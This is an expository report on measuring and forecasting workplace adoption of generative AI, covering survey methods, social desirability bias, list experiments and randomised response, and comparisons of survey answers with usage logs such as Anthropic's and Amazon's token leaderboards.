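Prediction errors for individual workers partly cancel out in an average. If a planner knows from an earlier, similar rollout how intentions translated into use, the predicted average for a department of 100 workers has a margin of about 1.7 uses either way. A study that publishes only the correlation between intentions and use doesn't provide this conversion rate. If every worker used a tool a fifth as often as they intended, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a forecast that took the intentions at face value would be five times too high.

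Averaging survey answers by department can help predict which departments will use a new technology most, up to a point. In a hypothetical organization with departments of 50 people, 10% of the variation in intention lies between departments, and intention and use correlate at .5 among individuals. If nothing else distinguishes the departments, their average intention and average use will correlate at about .81, and a survey will rank four out of five pairs of departments correctly. But people in the same department share a manager, a workload and a set of software permissions. If such shared conditions account for just 5% of the variation in individual use, the correlation falls to about .56, and the survey ranks roughly 69% of pairs correctly. Surveying more people in each department does not remove the effect of these conditions.

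### What happens when an experiment changes intentions

Even a strong correlation between intentions and use can't show that a campaign to raise intentions will raise use, since both may depend on something else, such as having a job that suits the tool. Experiments can test this directly. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments, many of them on health, in which a treatment had changed people's intentions compared with a control group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36.

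Webb and Sheeran found that the average treated person exceeded about 75% of the control group in strength of intention, but only about 64% in behaviour. Roughly half of the change in intention therefore carried over into behaviour. Less carried over where people had little control over the behaviour or acted out of habit, and both conditions are common in office work.

### ChatGPT in 11 Danish occupations

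The most detailed study of intentions to use generative AI at work is Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. They worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which can write to every resident through a digital mailbox. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they invited about 100,000 workers to take a survey, and about 18,000 completed it. The workers came from 11 occupations where ChatGPT could plausibly save time, including software developers, teachers, office clerks, lawyers and financial advisers.

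The 18% completion rate raises the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. The researchers tested this by offering entry to prize draws, with the prize randomly varied from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes brought in more people, who gave much the same answers as the others. Respondents also resembled the overall workforce in these occupations in age, sex, earnings and wealth, though they were about three years older on average.

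Each worker considered six tasks typical of their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time each took without loss of quality. Opinions varied widely, but on average workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time a typical colleague needed for 37% of the tasks, and the time they needed themselves for 32%. By then, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, and 29% had done so in the previous two weeks.

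When workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Part of the reason is that they did not expect to do about a fifth of these tasks in that period. Excluding those tasks raises the figure to a little under 30%. Most of the remaining workers said they needed training or that their employer restricted use.

Plans to use ChatGPT varied far more with previous use than with beliefs about its usefulness. In tasks with large expected time savings, 36.3% of those who had already used ChatGPT planned to use it, against 3.3% of those who never had. Yet users thought it could halve their time in 32.6% of tasks, and people who had never used it thought so in 30.6%. A survey of only how useful staff consider AI would not have revealed the elevenfold difference in their plans.

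The survey also included a randomised experiment with about 6,000 workers in each of two groups. The treatment group saw experts' ratings of the same six tasks beside their own, with a sentence or two explaining each. The control group saw only a summary of their own answers. Two weeks later the researchers asked both groups what they now believed and whether they had used ChatGPT, and about 4,050 people replied in full. All these results, including later ChatGPT use, are self-reported.

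| Outcome | Effect of seeing the experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, straight away | The gap between workers' and experts' ratings shrank by about 15% |
| Plans to use ChatGPT | Small change, not statistically significant |
| Beliefs, two weeks later | 55% to 85% of the initial shift remained |
| Use over the two weeks | No detectable change |

Humlum and Vestergaard take the result to confirm that obstacles such as employer restrictions keep workers from acting on their beliefs. The experiment supports this less strongly than it may seem. It randomised information, not training or permission, so the evidence for those obstacles is still what workers said about them. It was also too small to detect the expected effect. Beliefs and use were only loosely related at the outset. Given that relationship, a 15% shift in beliefs should have changed use by less than two percentage points, even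 for a worker who had disagreed with the experts on all six tasks, and the margin of error was nearly four points either way. The experiment can rule out a large increase in use from correcting people's beliefs, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

After the information campaign, the gap between women's beliefs and the experts' ratings shrank by 22%, compared with 9% for men, and women became slightly more likely to plan to use ChatGPT. Two weeks later, the extra shift in women's beliefs had disappeared, and their use had not measurably changed. Judged only by a questionnaire on the day, the campaign would have looked like a modest success with women.

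*The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), an earlier version of the study, differs slightly from the journal version that superseded it that December. The earlier abstract reports that the information shifted both beliefs and intentions, and it describes the study as a survey of 100,000 workers, which is the number invited.

These figures come from a survey taken about a year after ChatGPT's launch, when employers were often passive or restrictive about chatbots. The experts rated the abilities of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version at the time. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) adds a second survey from 2024 and covers 25,000 workers in all. By then, most employers in the same 11 occupations encouraged the use of chatbots, many had their own versions, and training was common. These measures raised adoption and narrowed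 the differences between groups of workers. The 23% is therefore a poor conversion rate for forecasting a rollout in 2026, though the gap between thinking a tool useful and planning to use it may well persist.

### The case for asking about intentions

Defenders of the acceptance models can reply that critics blame intention for errors caused by bad questions. By the matching principle, a question about a named tool, task and period should predict use better than a general one. Answers should also predict better when they are recent and when use is within the worker's control rather than dependent on other people.

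The Danish data give this defence some support. In the control group, workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they took on 31% of the tasks, and they planned to use it for 10% over the next two weeks. Those who answered the follow-up reported using it for 8%. Planned use was therefore a much better forecast than perceived usefulness, though still somewhat too high. That is respectable accuracy for a new technology, but the question was specific and covered a short period.

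The match is less impressive than it looks because the 8% comes from the smaller group who answered twice, and they may have wanted their second answers to agree with their first. The averages also hide individual errors, since a person who used ChatGPT without planning to cancels out another who planned to and didn't. These errors matter to a planner who must decide whom to train, but not to one who needs only the total number of users.

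Stated intentions also predict use better when people have experience with the technology, as the word-processor study showed. A company can let staff try a tool for a few weeks before asking what they intend, though some of the improvement will come from people reporting habits they already have. The survey then measures whether people intend to continue using the tool more than whether they intend to start, and it is little help in predicting what colleagues who weren't in the trial will do.

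Employers have much of the control over whether workers use a new tool. When the Danish workers who had never used ChatGPT said they wouldn't use it in the next fortnight, they were answering under the rules and training of late 2023. Over the following year their employers changed both, and adoption rose. Health research suggests that people who say they won't do something usually don't, but a worker's answer can depend on conditions that the employer is about to change. A survey can test for this by asking workers whether they would use the tool under current conditions, and then whether they would use it if they had a licence, training and permission. The second answer is about an imagined situation, so it needs a larger discount.

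## Detecting answers that conceal use or dislike

Even a precise question about a named tool gives a poor forecast if workers distort their answers. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that others will approve of. Workers tend to understate their AI use where colleagues look down on it, and to overstate their use or enthusiasm where managers demand AI.

### Why the bias can run either way

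Workers who hide their AI use may have good reason to. The software company Atlassian asked 961 American knowledge workers to judge identical work by a colleague. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that these workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague who had disclosed using AI for a high-visibility project. Some workers also disapprove of their own use. McNamara's *Workers feel using AI is 'cheating', hide AI use from employers* (2026) describes a survey by the company Employment Hero in which more than 40% of Australian workers agreed that AI feels like cheating.

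Other workers are under pressure to like AI. BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* reports a survey in which 75% of American full-time professionals said their employer expected them to use it, officially or unofficially. A lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues "are in love with AI". A survey of that lecturer's department would probably understate dislike of AI.

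The same person can distort their answers in both directions. GCheck's *The Automation Anxiety Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,500 US employees and found that 63% admitted lying about or exaggerating their AI skills, while 81% reported at least one act to discourage or limit AI use at work, so at least 44% reported both. The 81% probably includes some mild acts, and GCheck benefits when employers doubt what staff claim, but the overlap is too large to ignore.

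*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on social desirability bias, gives three reasons why people misreport. They may fear material consequences, such as losing a job, or worry about what others will think of them. They may also be unwilling to admit something to themselves, which can distort even answers that nobody else will see.

The review compares survey answers with records of what the same people did. People who had done something disreputable often denied it, but few people falsely confessed. In a study of Ugandan firms, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. For respectable acts such as voting, the errors were mostly false claims, which were more common when someone was listening. In a Norwegian experiment, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

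In WalkMe's August 2026 survey, the share of American workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year, as Lichtenberg reported. Such figures are hard to interpret because a fall could mean that fewer people do it or that fewer admit it.

### Students and their peers

The best-known study of hidden AI use, *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but about 90% said their peers did. Alex Imas told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that students typically said their peers used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one.

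The researchers then surveyed 98 undergraduates to find out what might explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were lazy or unable to do coursework independently. One respondent thought students feared expulsion. Imas believes the true share of users is close to 90%, though he had no record of what students actually did.

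The gap could also arise because students overestimate how much their peers use ChatGPT. They see it open on other people's laptops and hear people talk about it. Surveys have long found that students similarly overestimate how much their peers drink. One respondent suggested that a small group of heavy users made everyone think the habit was universal. The follow-up survey can't settle the matter, because its respondents were also guessing why other people had answered as they did.

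The wording of the question about peers is another problem. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that the average student used AI. If 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, and everyone in a fully informed and honest class would say so. University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* presents the 60% and the 90% as estimates of the same quantity, but they would be only if students had estimated what share of their peers used AI. The answers about days per week don't have this flaw, though they too could reflect overestimation.

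Students also differ from employees in that a university may punish AI use that an employer would require. Imas expects the gap to reverse in a workplace that pushes AI, with people saying they use it more than others do. An employer can therefore ask employees about their own use and about others' use to get a rough idea of whether they feel pressure to overstate or understate their own, but not of how far their answers are from the truth.

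### What changes when an evaluator can see AI use

The freelancers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* relied less on AI when an evaluator could see their reliance on it, and they did worse work as a result. In July 2025 the economist David Almog hired 450 Americans through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories for $10. For each image, workers chose a category, saw an AI recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. Their own first answers were right about 55% of the time, so switching usually helped.

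Almog promised to invite 30% of the workers back at double the pay, using scores from a human resources specialist. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same AI-assisted task.

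| Outcome | Evaluator saw accuracy only | Evaluator also saw AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog told half of them that the specialist already knew about their strong track records, but this made no difference. Some workers later said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

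Their fear of being marked down was realistic. Almog asked 93 returning workers, who had themselves worked under observation, to score 20 profiles of other workers, and paid them partly according to how well a worker they had rated highly later performed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy added about one point to a profile's score, while each extra point of reliance on AI took off 0.36. Using the AI's answer three more times therefore lowered the score slightly more than getting one image wrong.

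The experiment measured behaviour, not survey answers, and sorting images is simpler than most office work. But its conditions gave workers unusually little reason to worry about how AI use would look, and they still gave up accuracy that could have won them more work. Workers lose much less by shading a survey answer, so they are probably at least as likely to do so when a manager can read it.

### Three ways to ask indirectly

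Researchers have several ways of letting people answer a sensitive question without exposing themselves. An indirect question asks about other people.

1. Name a group that the respondent knows well, such as "the people in your team".
2. Ask about the respondent and the group in the same units, such as days of use per week.
3. Compare the averages.

Asking staff about their colleagues' use of a tool works only if they know what those colleagues do. A variation is better for detecting concealed dislike. A random half of the staff estimate how many people in their team would say they like the tool, and the other half estimate how many truly like it. If the first group's estimates are much higher, staff believe that their colleagues are hiding their opinions.

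A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. Suppose an employer wants to know how many staff avoid its AI assistant.

1. Divide the staff at random into two groups.
2. Show one group three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", "I changed teams this year" and "I took a training course last month". Ask how many are true, but not which.
3. Show the other group the same statements plus "I avoid the AI assistant when I can", and ask the same question.
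4. Subtract the first group's average from the second's.

If the average count of true statements is 1.90 without the statement about avoiding the assistant and 2.15 with it, the difference of 0.25 implies that 25% of staff avoid the assistant. The method assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that they count it when it is true. It doesn't protect anyone for whom all four statements are true, so the harmless statements should rarely all apply to the same person.

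List experiments are imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 1 in their counts, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so an estimate of 25% would have a confidence interval of 13% to 37%. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of less than 3 points. A list experiment would need about 21,000 people to match that.

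In randomised response, chance hides the answer.

1. Each person flips a coin in private.
2. If it lands heads, they answer the sensitive question truthfully. If it lands tails, they say yes regardless.
3. The researcher subtracts the yeses that the coin should have produced.

Suppose 62.5% of 1,000 people say yes. The coin accounts for about 50 points of that, so the other 12.5 points come from the half who answered the question. The estimate is 12.5 out of 50, or 25%. A single yes doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it, because the coin may have required it.

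| Method | Margin with 1,000 people, if the true share is 25% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | About 3 points | People shade their answers |
| Indirect question | Small, but it applies to people's guesses | People misjudge their colleagues |
| List experiment | About 12 points | People miscount or don't engage |
| Randomised response | About 6 points | People distrust or disobey the coin |

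### When indirect methods fail

Indirect methods usually produce higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions do. One analysis of many studies found that randomised response raised estimates by 11 points on average. Confusion can also raise an estimate, so the higher figure may not be the true one. When respondents are asked how many statements on a list are true of them, those who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four. The difference of 0.5 makes the added statement appear true of half of them. If a fifth of respondents did this, a statement true of 5% of staff would appear to be true of 14%.

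Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and the lists did worse than direct questions in both. In one, on taxes in Uganda, the false positive rate was about 18% with a list and 5% with a direct question. In the other, on voting, some people gave a plausible number without really counting.

In one set of experiments on randomised response, fewer than 23% of participants believed that the method fully protected their anonymity, although at least 79% said they understood the instructions. Some people refuse to say yes when the coin toss requires it, because it feels like a confession. If only 45% say yes when the coin alone should produce 50%, the estimated share whose true answer is yes is minus 10%. An elaborate procedure can also alert people that a question is sensitive.

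List experiments and coin-flip methods don't help when people are ashamed to admit something even to themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest then asking about other people, or opening with a short neutral sentence such as "People vary in how much they use the assistant." Evidence that such wording works is mixed.

The best test of a list experiment on AI use is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026 they surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Of the 504 asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The other 1,996 reported only how many statements were true on each of two lists, one of which included the statement about AI. Their answers gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a 95% range of 9.7% to 18.7%. That range includes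 11.3%, so anonymity made no clear difference.

Sehgal and colleagues also matched ChatGPT histories to research records for 408 weekly ChatGPT users on the platform, and found that 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one study. The 408 were not in the survey, but about 63% of the survey's respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the survey sample had used AI on a study, three times the estimate from the list experiment.

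Forgetting may explain some of that gap. The 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of them. A worker could easily forget asking ChatGPT about one study two years earlier, and a list doesn't help people remember. The 68% may also be somewhat too high, because a language model judged which chats had helped with a study, and one mistake was enough to count a non-user as a user. A question about the past month would have been easier to answer and to check.

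People also can't report breaking a rule they don't know about. Igor Chirikov's team used an indirect method in a 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 universities, and at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov told Kapoor that this figure was conservative because it included only students who recognised that their use was not allowed. Similarly, staff who think a chatbot is permitted will not report it as shadow AI, however well the survey protects them.

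### Surveys run by an employer

Employees have more reason to distort their answers when their employer runs the survey. Almog's freelancers changed their behaviour for an evaluator who could influence one $20 job, whereas a line manager can influence a person's pay for years. Workers in Pakistani football factories misled the owners about a new cutting tool to protect their earnings. Anyone judging a survey should therefore find out who could read the individual answers and who the staff thought could read them.

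Survey answers can identify people even without their names. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Department, job title and start date could identify most people in a company as easily. An employer can collect fewer of these details, have an outside body hold the answers, and refuse to report results for small groups. It should explain these protections briefly, since repeated assurances can make people suspicious.

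Layoffs make it riskier for workers to be honest about AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Many workers may therefore be cautious even if their employer has announced no layoffs. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which 62.8% of workers who were anxious about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing the work. At companies that had already made layoffs, the figure was 74.3%. Caldwell's article is a company blog post, so these numbers are weak evidence, but it is plausible that layoffs lead more workers to conceal their use of AI.

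An announcement of job cuts could lead some employees to hide their AI use to avoid looking replaceable and others to exaggerate it to look adaptable. A rise in reported enthusiasm after such an announcement may not reflect a change in attitudes.

An employer can measure how much its involvement affects answers by comparing two surveys. A random half of the staff gets the employer's usual survey, and the other half gets the same questions from an outside body that gives the employer only totals. With 500 replies from each half, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Staff may still hide some use or dislike from the outside body, so the difference is a minimum estimate of how much they conceal.

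Without such a test, the employer's policy is the best guide to whether employees overstate or understate their AI use. They are more likely to overstate it where appraisals reward AI use, and to understate it where the employer discourages it. Many companies approve one assistant and ban the rest, so the same employee may overstate their use of the official tool and conceal their use of a private one. A single question about "AI" would mix the two errors, so the survey should ask about approved and private tools separately.

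## Checking answers against usage records

An employer that asks staff whether they use a piece of software usually holds a log that can check the answers. Suppose a company asks 200 people whether they used its AI assistant last week. One hundred say yes, and the log also shows 100 users. The survey looks perfect until someone compares the answers with the log person by person. The numbers here are invented:

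| | Log shows use | Log shows no use |
|---|---|---|
| Said they used it | 60 | 40 |
| Said they did not | 40 | 60 |

Eighty of the 200 answers disagree with the log. Of the 40 people who wrongly claimed use, some may have wanted to please their manager and others may have counted a different chatbot. Of the 40 who wrongly denied it, some may be hiding their use and others may not have noticed that a button in their email program runs the assistant. Comparing totals would not reveal these errors or the reasons for them.

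### Linking a survey to a log

A fair comparison has four requirements.

- The same people. Each respondent needs a code that appears in both files. Because the log covers everyone, the employer can also compare the average use of people who answered with that of people who didn't, and so find out whether the respondents are typical.
- The same period. If the question is about the last seven days, the log should cover the seven days before that person answered. To calculate a conversion rate from stated intentions, it should cover the weeks after.
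- The same definition of use. Opening a program, submitting a prompt and using the result are different acts. A survey that asks "Do you use AI?" will disagree with the log of one approved assistant even if everybody is honest.
- Consent. Staff should know before the first question which records the employer will link, for which weeks, and who will see the result.

A survey linked to usage records with workers' consent is not anonymous, so it invites social desirability bias. Even if an outside body holds the linking codes and returns only totals, some workers will refuse consent, probably including those with the most to hide, so the linked sample will look more candid than the workforce is.

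Staff also have reason to ask who receives the log. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows*, reports that researchers at three American universities found that some common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. An employer should find out what data its own software shares before it promises confidentiality.

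### How well people estimate their own use

People misjudge how much they use technology even when they have little reason to lie. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in a meta-analysis comparing people's own estimates with logs, pooled 44 studies, with a combined sample of 52,007, that had both logged people's use of digital media and asked them about it. The correlation between the two was .38, so people's estimates accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use. Using such estimates to pick the heavier user of two people would give the right answer about 62% of the time, on the same bell-curve assumption as before.

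Group averages were little more accurate. Of 49 group average estimates compared with logged averages, only three were within 5% of the log, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. The pooled estimate was 21% above the logs, but its confidence interval ran from 6% below them to 54% above, so no standard correction will turn a survey figure into a usage figure. Parry and colleagues note that several studies found the size of the error depended partly on how heavily a person used the technology, so a correction that suits light users may be wrong for heavy ones.

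This is only indirect evidence about the workplace. Of the 66 correlations behind the .38, 62 concerned phones or social media and only one concerned computers. The logs in these studies also contain errors.

### Comparisons between different people

Most published comparisons of AI attitudes with AI usage records do not meet the first requirement, because the people surveyed are not the people whose usage was recorded.

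Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. The company recruited them through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. Of the participants, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, in which it collaborates with them on a task, and 35% as automation, in which it performs the task directly. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, 47% involved augmentation and 49% automation, and the rest were unclassified.

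The interviewees had a motive to stress collaboration, since 69% mentioned a social stigma against using AI at work. Some may also have overstated their own role when they first described their work. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many later described moments when the AI had driven the decisions. One artist estimated that 60% of the ideas came from the AI.

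But the 18-point gap could appear even if everyone had described themselves correctly, because the 65% counts people and the 47% counts conversations. If 65 people mostly collaborate with AI and hold 10 conversations a month each, while 35 mostly delegate and hold 20 each, the delegators are 35% of the people but account for 52% of the conversations. Anthropic lists other explanations besides misreporting: the samples differ, people may use other companies' AI for other tasks, and they may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. Its definition of automation also includes exchanges in which the user sends an email draft back for changes, which many workers would call collaborating.

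*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compared what workers want with what people do. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford University team surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. Workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want an AI system to take over tasks from their own occupation if it could handle them from start to finish. Before rating each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46% of the 844 tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

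The researchers then found that the ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation accounted for 1.26% of use in data from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Shao and colleagues conclude that early adopters and certain kinds of jobs dominate the logs, and that usage may lag behind what workers need.

The 1.26% share of use is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is not adjusted for the number of people in each occupation, so ten small occupations would have a small share however keen their members were. The usage data date from December 2024 and January 2025, mostly before the survey, and cover a single chatbot, whereas the survey asked about an imagined system that could do the whole task. To show that desire and use diverge, the researchers would need data on use per worker in each occupation, across all the main AI tools.

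Even so, the figure is a useful warning against estimating resistance from logs alone. An occupation can be almost absent from the records even though its members would welcome automation. Frequent use may also hide resistance. In the same survey, 28% of workers expressed fear, concern or other negative feelings when asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, and some of them presumably use it every day. Of those with negative feelings, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability and 23% feared for their jobs.

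In a third comparison, WalkMe asked 1,700 senior leaders how many applications their organisations used, and the average answer was 35. Its own software, running in more than 60 large organisations over 12 months, recorded an average of 661. WalkMe divides the difference, 626, by 35 and reports a "visibility gap" of 1,789%. For AI tools, the leaders' estimate was 21 and the recorded number was 80.

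WalkMe doesn't say whether the executives worked at the organisations whose software it recorded. Its customers may be larger than the firms in the survey, 48% of which had fewer than 5,000 employees, and larger firms tend to run more software. The definitions also differ. WalkMe counted every distinct application that employees opened during the year, which could include a website that one person visited once, whereas an executive probably thinks of software that the company bought. The measure also looks unstable across earlier editions, since the recorded number rose from 211 in 2024 to 625 in 2025, and firms adopting new software are unlikely to account for so large a rise. The finding gives good reason to doubt a manager's account of which tools staff use, but little idea of how wrong that account will be.

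### Answers linked to the same person's sessions

Anthropic has since linked individual respondents' answers to their behaviour. When it announced a monthly survey in April, Anthropic (2026) said it would combine the answers with usage data and might publish individual responses, with identifying details removed, from people who opted in. It invites a random sample of users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The June 2026 edition of the company's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, gives the first results. Anthropic randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

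These 9,700 people differ greatly from the general workforce. Everyone in the sample chose to complete the survey and used Claude often enough to have five sessions in about three weeks. Roughly 30% of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% are women, who had a smaller share of automated sessions than men in similar occupations. People who use Claude only through an employer's account may also be missing, because the invitations went to personal accounts. Most importantly, someone who refuses to use AI can't appear in the sample, so the survey can't measure how common refusal is.

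Within those limits, the survey and the logs partly agreed. Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The average answer was higher in occupations where Claude conversations covered more of the tasks, which suggests that people's views of AI reflect something real about their work. But people's estimates were consistently higher than the share of tasks in the logs.

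Anthropic suggests that few people do every task in their occupation and that the survey reached heavier users of AI. A simpler reason to expect a gap is that respondents said what AI *could* do, while the log records what people *did* with one company's model. Anthropic blurs this distinction in its discussion by taking the answers to mean that people use AI for more than its measure captures. Someone can believe that AI is able to write their monthly report and still write it themselves, and forecasting resistance requires knowing how often that happens.

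The link also let Anthropic compare people's answers with how much they delegated to Claude, which a separate survey could not do. For each person, it calculated the share of sessions in which Claude did the work with little human input. People with a higher share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, contact with other people and sense of meaning at work. The pattern barely changed after allowing for how long each person had used Claude. Enthusiasts may delegate more, or people who delegate may have seen the benefits.

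Twenty sessions is also a small sample of one person's habits. If half of someone's sessions are really automated, an estimate from 20 sessions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and an estimate from five has a standard error of 22. Random error this large may make the reported link between attitudes and behaviour weaker than the true one.

### Work that the log doesn't see

Company logs usually cover only company-provided tools, so staff who use shadow AI on a personal account or phone appear as non-users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that about two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools. In WalkMe's survey, 36% had used unapproved tools with confidential data, and a third did not know which AI applications their employer allowed.

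Estimates of resistance based on usage logs can be much too high when employees use private chatbots. In a firm of 1,000 people, for example, the log might show 400 using the official assistant. If 45% of the other 600 use a private chatbot for work, 270 of these apparent non-users do use AI but dislike, distrust or have never tried the official tool, and only 330 work without AI. The two groups call for different remedies, but the log doesn't distinguish them.

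Usage logs also don't record what people do after the tool produces its answer. In WalkMe's survey, half of the workers who used eight or more applications had stopped using AI in the middle of a task. Their session logs would show AI use, even though they finished by hand. Other people accept an answer, rewrite most of it and send the result. Relying on the logs in either case would overstate how much of the work the AI did.

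Prompt counts are also a poor basis for comparing tools or departments. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges between the user and Claude. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, a typical session with the same result contained one human prompt. Staff who moved from chat to Claude Code would hand over more of the work while sending far fewer prompts.

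Token counts are also a poor measure of enthusiasm, because they depend on the task. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and that suppliers often bill for. Work conversations on tasks typical of marketing managers used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those on editors' tasks. Conversations that built an app used more than three times the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of it. Ranking workers by tokens would therefore put the app builders at the top whether or not they liked the tool.

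### When companies rank staff by AI use

Staff can also raise their own usage scores. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun to track tokens on internal leaderboards. Amazon also gave staff MeshClaw, a tool for setting up AI agents to work on their behalf. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were running agents on unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts.

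Amazon had assured staff that the statistics would not affect their performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were watching. The company later let only the employees concerned and their managers see the team-wide figures. A second ranking, called Kirorank, scored people on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Amazon withdrew it after staff inflated those scores too, at the company's expense, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Neither report gives the number of people involved, so the episode shows that the metric encouraged gaming but not how much of Amazon's AI use was fake.

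A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or more than 700 million per worker, before the dashboard came down. She cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But she also reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. A very high token count may therefore come from either an agent stuck in a loop or someone who has rebuilt their job around AI.

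In an October 2026 memo to its software engineers, quoted in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), Amazon acknowledged "how deeply flawed these metrics are". It kept them, arguing that they had correlated well with the results that mattered and would continue to do so for some time. That may be right for comparisons between teams. But some of the output measures Amazon has used, such as the number of code changes, are also easy to inflate with AI, so the correlation could partly reflect padding in both sets of measures.

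The memo's practical advice is better than its defence of the numbers. It recommends that managers look at the lowest tenth of teams to find out why they aren't using AI effectively, and at the highest tenth to check that heavy use brings matching gains. It also recommends that engineers document why the tools don't help their work when that is the case. If they do, the company will have an explanation for each case of non-use, which a log can't provide.

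Targets can also push usage down. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 several companies that had encouraged heavy use were limiting it because of the cost. AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and Meta was curbing its spending on AI tools. An analyst comparing such a company's logs from spring and summer 2026 might see a sharp fall in use and mistake a budget cut for a loss of interest.

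The best available measure of token compliance in usage logs still comes from the Chinese medical-device firm, where researchers could read the queries. But this is a single company, and its rule was unusually blunt.

Surveys are a poor way to find out how much logged AI use is fake, because the pressure that inflates the logs also inflates the answers. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers overstate how much AI has helped them, and *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that some exaggerate their AI skills for fear of losing their jobs. In a company with a usage target, a survey and a log may agree and both be too high.

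### Anxious employees who report heavy use

Employees can use a tool heavily and still dislike it, even where nobody manipulates the usage log. Ferrazzi Greenlight's *Why AI Adoption Stalls, According to Industry Data* reports a survey of more than 2,000 employees in the United States and Europe, which the consultancy ran with the research firm Fractional Insights in autumn 2025. Ten questions measured what the two firms call "AI angst", including worries about being replaced, losing value as an employee and becoming less intelligent.

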